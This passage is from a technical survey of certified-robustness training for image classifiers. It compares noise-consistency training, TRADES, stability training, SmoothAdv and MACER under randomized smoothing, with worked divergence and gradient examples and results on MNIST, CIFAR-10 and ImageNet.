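Using few draws makes the penalty too small on average. The average of two predictions lies halfway between them, so each prediction is closer to this average than it typically is to the true average over all the noise. When the predictions nearly agree, KL grows with the square of the difference, and the expected penalty with m draws is about (1 − 1/m) times its true value, or half for two draws and seven eighths for eight. Going from two draws to eight therefore acts partly like raising λ. This cannot fully explain the gain at σ = 1.0, because doubling λ from 5 to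 10 with two draws slightly lowered the ACR, to 1.735, and reduced clean accuracy by almost a point, while the extra draws left clean accuracy unchanged. A better estimate of the average prediction probably also helps a little. Jeong and Shin ran this test only on MNIST, with LeNet, a small early network.

### Training time and other networks

For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin timed each method on a single graphics card, an Nvidia Titan X:

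| Training method | Settings to choose | Peak memory | Training time | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | – | 2.9 GB | 4.6 hours | 0.525 |
| With noise consistency | 2 | 2.9 GB | 8.7 hours | 0.720 |
| SmoothAdv | 4 | 3.0 GB | 23.1 hours | 0.717 |
| MACER | 4 | 9.4 GB | 14.1 hours | 0.691 |

Noise consistency takes 1.9 times as long as Gaussian augmentation, as expected from using two noisy copies instead of one. SmoothAdv takes 2.7 times as long as noise consistency because it runs an attack before every update, and MACER needs many noisy copies per image. Each method ran in its inventors' released code, so some of the difference may come from how efficient that code is. These times exclude the search for good settings, and the SmoothAdv network in the table is the best of hundreds that Salman and colleagues trained.

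The ACRs on CIFAR-10 come from single runs, as a reviewer pointed out, so the difference of 0.003 between noise consistency and SmoothAdv is too small to rank them. The gain of 0.195 over Gaussian augmentation is much larger, and others have obtained gains of similar size. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues ran the released code at σ = 1.0 for *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), and noise consistency raised the ACR from 0.492 to 0.762 with clean accuracy unchanged at 46%. Jeong and Shin had reported a rise from 0.542 to 0.756.

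Nandi and colleagues also trained a network with noise consistency at σ = 0.25 and certified it at σ = 0.30. The higher certification noise raised its ACR from 0.545 to 0.584 but lowered its clean accuracy by 1.6 points. Cohen and colleagues had found that Gaussian augmentation works best when the two noise levels match, so networks trained for consistency may tolerate somewhat more noise than was used in training.

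All of these CIFAR-10 results use ResNet-110. Jeong and Shin repeated the comparison on two smaller networks at σ = 0.5, again with λ = 10. Each cell below gives the ACR, followed by clean accuracy:

| Training method | ResNet-110 | ResNet-20 | DenseNet-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.525 / 65.7% | 0.524 / 67.0% | 0.494 / 65.0% |
| With noise consistency | 0.720 / 64.3% | 0.686 / 60.5% | 0.661 / 59.1% |
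| SmoothAdv, standard settings | 0.689 / 64.4% | 0.692 / 63.0% | 0.671 / 61.6% |
| SmoothAdv, best settings for ResNet-110 | 0.717 / 53.1% | 0.682 / 50.8% | 0.659 / 49.4% |
| MACER | 0.691 / 64.2% | 0.661 / 63.0% | 0.641 / 62.0% |

The same λ raised the ACR by more than 0.16 on every network, so the gain does not depend on one architecture. Jeong and Shin emphasise that the best SmoothAdv settings for ResNet-110 were not the best for the other networks, whereas their own setting carried over. However, noise consistency lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points on ResNet-110 and by about 6 points on the two smaller networks, where SmoothAdv with standard settings had both a higher ACR and higher clean accuracy. Perhaps a small network has too little capacity to be both accurate and consistent under heavy noise, in which case a smaller λ might suit it better. Jeong and Shin don't report results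 for other values of λ on these networks.

### Other kinds of noise

Nothing in the training step depends on the noise being Gaussian. To certify against L1 perturbations with Laplace noise, one would draw d1 and d2 from a Laplace distribution, leave the rest of the step as it is, and use the matching radius formula afterwards. The derivation needs only a new threshold for p_A:

| Noise in each coordinate | Norm | Certified radius | The radius is below ε when p_A is below |
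|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation σ | L2 | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) | Φ(ε/σ) |
| Laplace, scale b | L1 | −b · log(2(1 − p_A)) | 1 − ½ · e^(−ε/b) |
| Uniform between −b and b | L1 | 2b(p_A − ½) | ½ + ε/(2b) |

Jeong and Shin mention Laplace noise as a possible extension but did not test it. The loss would probably help more with Laplace noise than with uniform noise, because near-unanimous votes increase the Laplace radius more. Under Laplace noise, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3b to the radius. Under uniform noise, the same change adds little, and the radius cannot exceed b even if every vote agrees, so consistency can make the bound zero only for ε up to b. However, Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise gives better L1 certificates, so in practice people would choose the noise for which extra consistency helps least.

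Nandi and colleagues wanted certificates in both norms from a single network. They train on the sum of a Gaussian draw and a uniform draw, then certify once with each kind of noise separately. Because training and certification now use different noise, they add a penalty that ties the predictions together:

KL(F(x + δ_GU)||F(x + δ_G)) + KL(F(x + δ_GU)||F(x + δ_U)),

where δ_G is Gaussian, δ_U is uniform and δ_GU is a draw of the combined noise. Like the loss of Jeong and Shin, this compares noisy copies with each other and leaves out the clean image, but the prediction under combined noise takes the place of the average. In one setting on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the L2 ACR from 0.570 to 0.742 and lowered clean accuracy from 61.8% to 59.3%.

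At about 60% clean accuracy, their complete method reached an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.783 in L1 and 0.742 in L2. The original noise-consistency loss with Gaussian noise reached 0.734 in both. The original loss has the same figure for both norms because a perturbation's L1 length is never smaller than its L2 length, so every certified L2 radius is also a valid L1 radius. Most of the improvement is in L1, and part of it comes from certifying twice and keeping the larger radius.

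The noise can also be a random transformation of the whole image, such as a rotation. *TSS* (2020) certifies classifiers against such transformations by smoothing over random amounts of them. In training, it transforms each image at random and applies the consistency loss of Jeong and Shin to the transformed images with a weight of 10. It also adds Gaussian noise for the transformations whose certificate requires it. The paper attributes its results to better certification and smoothing and says that the training settings were not tuned, so it shows that the loss can be used with image transformations but not how much it contributes.

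## The three losses on one input, and the choice of divergence

TRADES, stability training and noise-consistency training can react very differently to the same predictions. Take a photograph of a cat and a network that chooses between three classes:

| Input | Cat | Dog | Rabbit | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | cat |
| First noisy copy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat |
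| Second noisy copy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | cat |
| Worst copy the attack finds | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | dog |

The network labels the clean image and both noisy copies correctly, but it labels the attacked copy as a dog. Training with each loss would produce a different network, so the example only shows how each loss would change this one.

### What each loss penalises

TRADES compares the clean prediction with the worst one. The KL divergence between them is

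0.90 · log(0.90/0.30) + 0.08 · log(0.08/0.60) + 0.02 · log(0.02/0.10) = 0.989 − 0.161 − 0.032 = 0.80.

Stability training compares the clean prediction with the prediction on each noisy copy, which gives losses of 0.23 and 0.37, or 0.30 on average. Noise-consistency training averages the two noisy predictions to get (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), without using the clean image. Both noisy predictions are close to this average, so the mean KL divergence is just 0.006. The entropy of the average is 0.93, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10.

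With typical weights, the full losses are:

| Loss | Label term | Weighted KL term | Weighted entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 0.11 | 4.77 | – | 4.88 |
| Stability training, γ = 6 | 0.11 | 1.79 | – | 1.89 |
| Noise consistency, λ = 10, η = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.12 |

Nearly all of the TRADES loss comes from disagreement, while the KL term makes up only about 5% of the noise-consistency loss. The loss totals can't be used to rank the methods, because the weights and label terms differ.

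The gradients show what an update would change. For KL(p||q), the gradient on the logit of class c is

- q_c − p_c for the second prediction, q, and
- p_c · (log(p_c/q_c) − KL(p||q)) for the first prediction, p.

Updates move against the gradient, so a negative value raises the logit. The same weights produce all four predictions, so the logits cannot move independently. The gradients show only the direction in which the loss pushes each logit.

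For TRADES, the gradient on the worst copy is −0.60 for cat and +0.52 for dog, so the update moves the wrong answer towards the right one. On the clean image, the gradient for cat is +0.27, so the update also makes the network less sure of a correct answer. At β = 6, this gradient grows to 1.64, while the label term contributes only 0.10 in the opposite direction. This is probably one reason a large β lowers clean accuracy.

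Stability training has a milder version of the same effect. The gradients for cat are −0.30 and −0.40 on the two noisy copies and +0.18 on the clean image. The votes are already right, but the loss still makes the noisy predictions more confident and the clean one less confident.

In noise-consistency training, the label and entropy terms push the logit for cat up by a total of 0.25 on the first noisy copy, and the KL term pushes it down by the same amount because the prediction on this copy is more confident than the average. On the second copy, all three terms push the logit up, by a total of 0.55. The loss therefore leaves the more confident prediction where it is until the less confident one reaches a similar level.

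### Four hard cases

A consistency term measures only agreement between predictions, which does not guarantee a large certified radius around the right answer. The four cases below show how much agreement and certified radius can differ. The image is still a cat, σ is 0.5, and sampling limits the radius to about 1.9.

- **Uniform output.** The network gives every class a probability of one third on every input.
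- **Steady wrong answer.** It gives dog 0.98 and the other two classes 0.01 each on the clean image and on every copy.
- **Steady 51–49.** It gives cat 0.51 and dog 0.49 on the clean image and on every copy.
- **Confident but flipping.** It gives cat 0.98 on the clean image and on 90% of noisy copies, but gives dog 0.98 on the other 10%.

| Case | TRADES KL | Stability KL | Noise-consistency KL | Entropy of the average | Label loss on noisy copies | Certified radius |
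|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.9 or none |
| Steady wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 1.9, for "dog" |
| Steady 51–49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| Confident but flipping | 0 or 4.45 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

All three KL terms are zero for a uniform output, even though the network has learned nothing. The radius depends on how the software breaks ties. If it always picks the first class, every copy gets the same vote and the radius is the largest possible. If tiny fluctuations break the ties, the votes split roughly evenly and the certification procedure abstains. The entropy term and the label term of each loss both penalise this output.

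For the steady wrong answer, the KL terms are again zero and the entropy is low, so only the label term corrects the mistake. The certificate is valid, but a user who doesn't know the true label would see only a large radius.

Zhang and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem in the toy example where narrow stripes alternate between two classes. Their loss leads to the Bayes classifier as β shrinks to zero and to the classifier that always predicts "positive" as β grows without limit.

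The steady 51–49 network has the largest radius that sampling allows, because its vote is unanimous. If instead the votes themselves are split, with the network confidently predicting cat on 51% of the noisy copies and dog on the other 49%, the radius is only about 0.01. The stability term then rises to 2.2 and the noise-consistency term to 1.6.

In the flipping case, the noise-based terms and the radius both reflect the flips under noise. The TRADES term is 4.45 if the attack finds a flip within its much smaller ball and zero if it doesn't, regardless of how often the prediction flips under heavier noise.

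Under Gaussian augmentation, the flipping network has a lower label loss than the steady 51–49 one (0.48 against 0.67), although its radius is only a third as large. Adding the KL and entropy terms with λ = 10 and η = 0.5 reverses the order, giving a full loss of 5.85 for the flipping network and 1.02 for the steady one. This is the clearest case for a noise-consistency term, because ordinary cross-entropy alone favors the network with the smaller certified radius.

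These values for the flipping network are averages over all the noise. With the usual two draws per image, both copies get the same answer 82% of the time, and the KL term is zero. The other 18% of the time it is 1.59, so training penalises occasional flips through rare, large corrections.

### Comparing the divergences

Other measures of disagreement could replace KL in all three losses. Reversed KL puts the altered copy's prediction first. Cross-entropy adds the entropy of the first prediction to KL, and squared error sums the squared differences between the probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two predictions from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

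The table gives the value of each measure between the clean prediction and the worst copy's prediction, along with its gradients with respect to the cat logit. The last two columns use a confidently wrong prediction, (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), in place of the worst copy's.

| Measure | Value | Gradient on the copy | Gradient on the clean image | On a confidently wrong copy | On the clean image in that case |
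|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, clean prediction first | 0.80 | −0.60 | +0.27 | −0.89 | +0.57 |
| KL, copy first | 1.04 | −0.64 | +0.60 | −0.07 | +0.89 |
| Cross-entropy, clean prediction first | 1.17 | −0.60 | +0.03 | −0.89 | +0.33 |
| Squared error | 0.64 | −0.44 | +0.19 | −0.04 | +0.29 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.21 | −0.13 | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.10 |

The direction of KL matters most when the copy is confidently wrong. Putting the clean prediction first pulls most strongly on the copy, towards "cat", while the reverse order hardly moves the copy and pulls the clean prediction towards the error. Both TRADES and the KL form of stability training put the clean prediction first, which is the better choice if the clean prediction is usually more accurate.

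Squared error and Jensen–Shannon also have little effect on a confidently wrong copy. Their gradient on the cat logit has the copy's probability for cat as a factor, which is only 0.01 here. Limiting the influence of outliers can help when they are images that can't be classified correctly anyway, but it is a drawback for a certificate, because confidently wrong noisy copies are the ones that reduce p_A.

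Applying squared error to the logits instead of the probabilities avoids this problem. In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) found that it outperformed KL for training a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". They also showed that KL resembles logit matching when a high temperature softens both predictions. Their result may not carry over to robustness, since their teacher is already trained and their student faces no adversarial attacks. Adversarial logit pairing also penalised a distance between logits, and most of its apparent robustness disappeared under stronger attacks.

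The noise-consistency term is close to a Jensen–Shannon divergence, except that it measures KL from the average to each copy instead of from each copy to the average. Both versions give 0.006 for the two noisy copies in the example, but they differ more when the copies confidently disagree. If one copy puts 0.98 on cat and the other puts 0.98 on dog, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.63, close to its limit, while the noise-consistency term is 1.59 and would keep growing if the copies became more confident.

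TRADES also uses a divergence to search for the worst copy, and the best measure for that search may be different. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) compared three measures within its own training method and found that KL produced less robust networks than either cross-entropy or a margin loss, which compares the logit of the true class with the largest other logit. Both alternatives use the label, so maximizing them directly favors a misclassification, whereas maximizing KL only favors a change in the prediction. The comparison covers a single method with two settings, so it is not strong evidence against the search in TRADES.

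### Stopping the gradient on one side

Training code can stop the gradient through one of the two predictions, treating it as a constant, so that the weight update uses only the gradient through the other. TRADES normally uses the gradients through both.

Stopping the gradient on the clean side turns the clean prediction into a fixed soft label for the copy. In the example with β = 6, the total gradient for cat on the clean image changes from +1.54 to −0.10, because only the label term is left. The loss no longer directly lowers the network's confidence on clean images. But the consistency term now pulls only the copy's prediction towards the clean one, and that target stays at 0.90 or rises further, which may be out of reach for a difficult image. KL and cross-entropy also give the same update when the clean side is fixed, as they do in the search for the worst copy.

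Stopping the gradient on the copy's side instead would be a mistake, because the copy's prediction would stay wrong and the consistency term could shrink only by making the clean prediction worse.

For noise-consistency training, letting the gradient flow through the average makes little difference. The gradients of the KL term for cat on the two copies are +0.0246 and −0.0255 with that flow, and +0.0250 and −0.0250 without it. The average is close to the point that minimises the summed divergence, so moving it slightly would hardly change the penalty.

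When the gradient flows through both sides, KL and cross-entropy can push the clean prediction in opposite directions. In the stability example with γ = 6, the total gradient for cat on the clean image is +0.98 with KL, which lowers the network's confidence, and −0.48 with cross-entropy, which raises it. This difference may help explain why the results of Carmon and colleagues, who used KL, conflict with those of Jeong and Shin, who used cross-entropy. A poorly chosen weight is an unlikely explanation, because Jeong and Shin tried five weights between 1 and 20 and reported the one with the highest ACR at each noise level, which was 2 at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, and 1 at σ = 1.0. The form of the loss is a more plausible cause, although the training recipes also differed.

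### The entropy term and the drift towards uniform

Without an entropy term, a network can reduce the disagreement between its noisy predictions by making them less confident. Suppose an update halves every logit in the example. The two noisy predictions become (0.47, 0.33, 0.19) and (0.43, 0.38, 0.19), and the noise-consistency KL falls from 0.0059 to 0.0014. The votes do not change, but the label loss rises by 0.20.

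At λ = 10, becoming vague lowers the weighted KL term by only 0.05 but raises the label loss by 0.20, so the total loss rises. At λ = 50, it lowers the weighted KL term by 0.23, so the total loss would fall without the entropy term. But the entropy of the average also rises by 0.12, which adds 0.06 to the loss at η = 0.5. The increases then sum to 0.26, so becoming vague again raises the total loss.

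On MNIST at σ = 1.0, Jeong and Shin compared their full loss with the KL term alone (η = 0) and with the squared error between two noisy predictions. Both alternatives improved certified robustness over Gaussian augmentation, but neither reached the ACR of the full loss. With large weights, both often pushed the predictions too close to uniform.

The earlier draft of their paper gives detailed figures for this comparison. The cross-entropy rows show the draft's full loss, which weights the KL and entropy terms equally.

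| Penalty added to Gaussian augmentation | Weight | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.620 | 96.4% | 10.8% |
| Squared error | 20 | 1.677 | 93.6% | 18.4% |
| Squared error | 50 | 1.603 | 92.5% | 14.5% |
| Squared error | 100 | 1.570 | 91.5% | 14.3% |
| KL alone | 20 | 1.713 | 94.0% | 21.4% |
| KL alone | 50 | 1.707 | 93.4% | 22.6% |
| KL alone | 100 | 1.683 | 92.7% | 22.6% |
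| Cross-entropy | 10 | 1.743 | 94.2% | 22.7% |
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 1.750 | 92.5% | 26.8% |

KL alone at weight 20 and cross-entropy at weight 10 have nearly the same clean accuracy, so comparing them is the best way to judge the entropy term. Cross-entropy's ACR is 0.030 higher, whereas ACR varies by only about 0.002 between random seeds. The entropy term therefore does more than move the network along the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

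The ranking of squared error below KL is less certain, because equal weights do not make the two penalties equally strong. On the two noisy copies in the example, the squared error is 0.02, more than three times the KL term, so a weight of 20 gives a heavier penalty with squared error than with KL. The published version of the ablation included a weight as low as 5 and produced the same ranking, which supports it. All of these results come from MNIST, though, and could differ on a dataset whose classes are easier to confuse.

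An entropy term keeps the network from making uncertain predictions, but a network that confidently gives every input the same answer makes both the KL and entropy terms zero. In the draft, cross-entropy with a weight of 40 produced a network with 11.3% certified accuracy at every listed radius from 0 to 2.5 and an ACR of 0.432. These results match what we would expect from a network that answers "1" for every image. About 11.3% of the MNIST test images show the digit 1, and multiplying that share by the largest radius sampling allows at σ = 1.0, about 3.8, gives the same ACR. The collapse was sudden, since the network still had 81.6% clean accuracy at a weight of 35. With KL alone, the network had lost less than four points of clean accuracy at a weight of 100.

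The published loss gives the entropy its own small weight, η, which should reduce this risk because λ can then increase without increasing η. Some risk remains, since the published version still has near-chance accuracy at λ = 50.

### Splitting KL into two parts

Since KL has a separate gradient formula for each of the two predictions, one could try to adjust its effect on each separately. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*. They prove that minimising KL by gradient descent is equivalent to minimising the sum of a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy with soft labels. They call this sum the decoupled KL loss.

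The cross-entropy part updates the second prediction, with gradient q_c − p_c. The squared-error part updates the first and works on differences between logits. If u are the logits behind p and v the logits behind q, its gradient on u_c is

Σ_k p_c p_k · [(u_c − u_k) − (v_c − v_k)].

This formula compares how far class c leads each other class in the two predictions, and weights each comparison by the product of the two classes' probabilities. In the TRADES example, cat leads dog by 2.42 logits on the clean image, while dog leads cat by 0.69 on the worst copy. The difference of 3.11, multiplied by the weight 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.072, gives 0.224. Comparing cat with rabbit adds 0.049, for a total of 0.273, the same gradient on the clean image as before.

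Cui and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this structure, the first being its asymmetry. In knowledge distillation, the teacher supplies the first prediction and does not change, so the squared-error part has nothing to update and training uses only the cross-entropy part. They remove the asymmetry so that the squared-error part can also train the student. Removing it from TRADES with the weights unchanged would make the gradient for cat on the worst copy grow from −0.60 to −0.87, while the clean image would still receive +0.27.

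The second weakness is that the weights come from a single image's prediction. If the clean prediction is (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the weight on the comparison between cat and dog falls from 0.072 to 0.001, and the squared-error part nearly vanishes. An image on which the network is confidently wrong also gets misleading weights. Cui and colleagues therefore add information about the whole class to reduce the bias from individual images. In the conference version, they called the resulting loss the improved KL loss. In the journal version, which *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* accepted in 2026, they added a smoother weight function that is meant to help training converge for classes to which the teacher gives high scores. They call this version of the loss the generalized KL loss.

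They tested the generalized loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on models that link images with text. They report the best robustness on RobustBench at the time and competitive results in distillation. A leaderboard position does not isolate the effect of the loss, because entries can also differ in architecture, training data and recipe. The same changes might help a noise-based loss, but RobustBench scores don't measure certified radii.

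Others have begun to use the improved KL loss as a training objective. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses it to fine-tune networks that are already adversarially trained. It takes ten gradient steps to find the perturbed copy of the input that maximises the loss, then trains on that copy. Fine-tuning lasts one epoch on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper describes the improved loss as equivalent to KL during optimisation, but strictly only the decoupled form is, because the improved version is designed to change the gradients.

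### The three losses side by side

The choice of divergence changes how strongly the loss moves each prediction, but the three methods differ more in which predictions they compare and where they use the label. The table assumes a ten-step attack for TRADES, one noisy copy for stability training and two for noise consistency. A pass is one forward and backward run through the network.

| | TRADES | Stability training | Noise-consistency training |
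|---|---|---|---|
| Points compared | Clean image and worst copy | Clean image and noisy copy | Noisy copies and their average prediction |
| Source of the perturbation | Attack within a small ball | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise |
| Where the label is used | Clean image | Clean image | Every noisy copy |
| Passes per image and update | About 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Certificate | None | Only through randomized smoothing | Only through randomized smoothing |

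## How much clean accuracy each loss gives up for certified accuracy

Stability training and noise-consistency training both depend on randomized smoothing for a certificate, so a single experiment can measure how much clean accuracy each gives up. Jeong and Shin ran one on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-110 throughout and certifying each network at the noise level σ used to train it. Clean accuracy here means certified accuracy at radius zero. The comparison also includes SmoothAdv and MACER, two earlier methods that enlarge the certified radius without a consistency term.

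### SmoothAdv and MACER

SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, is adversarial training aimed at the smoothed classifier. Its attack works on the average probability of the true class over M noisy copies:

x* = the x′ within ε of x that maximises −log((1/M) · Σ F_y(x′ + δ_i)).

The noise draws δ_i stay fixed while x′ moves, so all the noisy copies shift together. The attack therefore searches for a shift that worsens the network's predictions across the copies as a whole, not just at one point. Training then minimises the label loss on noisy copies of x*. Unlike TRADES, SmoothAdv uses the label to define the worst x′ and has no separate term for the clean image.

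The standard setting uses ten gradient steps within an L2 radius of 1.0 and eight noisy copies. At σ = 0.5, the best setting in Salman and colleagues' search uses an attack radius of about 2.0 and two copies.

MACER needs no attack. It works with a "soft" radius, which it computes from average probabilities instead of votes:

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(average probability of the true class) − Φ⁻¹(largest average probability of another class)).

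One term of MACER's loss is the cross-entropy of the average prediction. The other increases the soft radius, up to a cap, only for images that the average prediction classifies correctly, because a larger radius around a wrong answer would be worthless.

### The price of each method at σ = 0.5

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four radii.

| Training method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
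|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| Stability training | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 9.6% |
| Noise consistency, λ = 10 | 64.3% | 50.6% | 36.2% | 22.8% |
| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% |
| SmoothAdv, standard | 64.4% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 21.8% |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% |
| SmoothAdv, tuned, with noise consistency, λ = 1 | 52.3% | 45.1% | 37.8% | 29.9% |

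Compared with Gaussian augmentation, noise consistency gives up 1.4 points of clean accuracy and gains 14.2 points of certified accuracy at radius 1.0. Tuned SmoothAdv gains 15.2 points at that radius but gives up 12.6 points of clean accuracy. Its advantage over noise consistency grows with the radius and reaches 6.3 points at 1.5, so it makes sense for a user who expects large perturbations and can accept many more errors on ordinary images. MACER and standard SmoothAdv are close to noise consistency at every radius in the table, but slightly below it from 0.5 on.

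The cross-entropy form of stability training has the worst ratio, losing 5.1 points of clean accuracy for a gain of 1.9 points in certified accuracy at radius 1.0. Carmon and colleagues got a much better ratio from the KL form, but they used a different training recipe and σ = 0.25.

A later rerun is kinder to stability training. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, compared it with Gaussian augmentation again and obtained these results:

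| σ | Clean accuracy, Gaussian augmentation | Clean accuracy, stability training | ACR, Gaussian augmentation | ACR, stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 73.0% | 0.424 | 0.420 |
| 0.5 | 65.7% | 62.1% | 0.525 | 0.531 |
| 1.0 | 47.1% | 43.0% | 0.511 | 0.514 |

In the 2020 figures, stability training trailed Gaussian augmentation by 0.016 in ACR at σ = 1.0, its only sizeable deficit. That deficit is absent from the newer figures, mainly because the ACR of Gaussian augmentation is now 0.511 instead of 0.542. The older value may come from a smaller test sample, since all ten certified accuracies in that row of the 2020 table are multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be with 500 test images. The rows for most other methods show no such pattern. In the newer figures, the cross-entropy form of stability training lowers clean accuracy by about four points at every noise level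 and leaves the average radius roughly unchanged.

### Adding consistency to SmoothAdv

Jeong and Shin also added the noise-consistency term to the tuned SmoothAdv networks, with a weight of only 1 or 2. The ACR rose from 0.544 to 0.548 at σ = 0.25 and from 0.717 to 0.726 at σ = 0.5. These gains are small, perhaps because a network that already withstands shifts of the whole noise distribution makes similar predictions on different noisy copies of an input.

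The effect was larger at σ = 1.0, where the ACR rose from 0.785 to 0.816, the highest in the comparison, but clean accuracy fell from 45.6% to 41.7%. The combined method had lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv alone at radii up to 1.0 and higher certified accuracy from 1.25. At 2.25, it certified 17.3% of images, compared with 14.9% for SmoothAdv. Whether this trade-off is an improvement depends partly on how much one trusts the ACR.

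### Raising σ costs far more than raising λ

Someone training a smoothed classifier with noise consistency has two ways to trade clean accuracy for robustness. They can train and certify with more noise, or they can give the consistency term more weight. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 responds very differently to the two:

| Training method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 76.6% | 65.7% | 47.2% |
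| Noise consistency, λ = 10 | 77.8% | 64.3% | 46.3% |
| Stability training | 72.3% | 60.6% | 43.5% |
| MACER | 79.5% | 64.2% | 41.4% |

Gaussian augmentation loses 29 points of clean accuracy when σ rises from 0.25 to 1.0. Adding the consistency term lowers clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points. It raises clean accuracy by 1.2 points at σ = 0.25 and, with λ = 5, by about a point at σ = 1.0. MACER has the highest clean accuracy of the four methods at σ = 0.25 and the lowest at σ = 1.0.

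A moderate λ can lower clean accuracy more than this. On the two smaller networks that Jeong and Shin tried, the same λ lowered it by about six points, and on MNIST at σ = 1.0, a λ of 50 brought it close to chance.

Comparing the methods at a fixed σ also understates the benefit of consistency, because a user can often choose σ. A network whose predictions are more consistent under noise can certify a given radius at a lower σ. For each radius, the next table uses the σ and λ with the highest certified accuracy and gives the same network's clean accuracy in brackets.

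| Radius | Gaussian augmentation | Noise consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.2% (76.6%), σ = 0.25 | 68.8% (77.8%), σ = 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 42.8% (65.7%), σ = 0.5 | 58.1% (75.8%), σ = 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 32.5% (65.7%), σ = 0.5 | 46.7% (75.8%), σ = 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 22.0% (65.7%), σ = 0.5 | 36.2% (64.3%), σ = 0.5 |

At radius 0.75, noise consistency gives 14 points higher certified accuracy and 10 points higher clean accuracy. In this comparison, the consistency loss keeps clean accuracy higher because the user doesn't have to increase σ. This advantage disappears at radius 1.0, which no network can certify at σ = 0.25.

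Many papers report results in this format, which can mislead. At radius 0.5, the rule picks σ = 0.5 over σ = 0.25 for Gaussian augmentation because it certifies 0.6 points more, which lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists "Consistency" at radius 1.0 with 37.8% certified and 52.3% clean accuracy, but those figures are for SmoothAdv with the consistency term added. Without SmoothAdv, the consistency term gives 36.2% certified and 64.3% clean accuracy, so nearly all of the apparent drop in clean accuracy comes from SmoothAdv.

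Too much noise lowers even the average certified radius (ACR). In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) raised σ from 0.12 to 3.00 with Gaussian augmentation. The mean radius of correctly classified images grew from 0.34 to 1.80, but the ACR peaked at 0.51 for σ = 0.5 and then fell to 0.32 because so many images were misclassified. *CEAR* (2026), a paper on certified ensembles of several networks, finds that a larger σ makes certified accuracy decline more slowly at large radii but lowers it at smaller ones.

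Some classes lose much more clean accuracy than others. In experiments by Mohapatra and colleagues, accuracy on cats, the worst class at both noise levels, fell from 67.8% at σ = 0.12 to 20.8% at σ = 1.0, while accuracy on the best class fell from 93.4% to 72.8%. Average clean accuracy hides this difference, and a consistency term doesn't specifically correct it. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) addresses the problem by fine-tuning and reports better certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than four earlier methods, both overall and for the worst class, at σ = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5.

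### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Jeong and Shin trained a ResNet-50 with λ = 5 and did not search for a better weight. At σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was:

| Radius | Gaussian augmentation | Noise consistency | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 41% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 37% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 32% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 28% | 30% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 24% | 27% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 21% | 25% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 17% | 20% |
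| 3.5 | 9% | 14% | 15% |

The consistency term lowers accuracy by one to three points up to radius 1.0 and raises it by two to six points from 1.5 on. SmoothAdv is one point less accurate than noise consistency on clean images and one to four points more accurate from radius 1.0 on, but it requires running an attack during training. Noise consistency therefore seems to compare less favourably with SmoothAdv here than on CIFAR-10.

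These figures come from 500 test images, so one percentage point is five images, and each accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about two points. The three-point loss on clean images could be partly chance. The gain at large radii is more convincing because it appears at every radius from 1.5 on. However, these are not independent tests, since each image certified at 3.5 also counts at all smaller radii.

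The trade-off is better at σ = 0.5. Clean accuracy falls from 57% to 55%, but certified accuracy rises from 46% to 50% at radius 0.5 and from 37% to 44% at radius 1.0.

### Why TRADES needs a separate table

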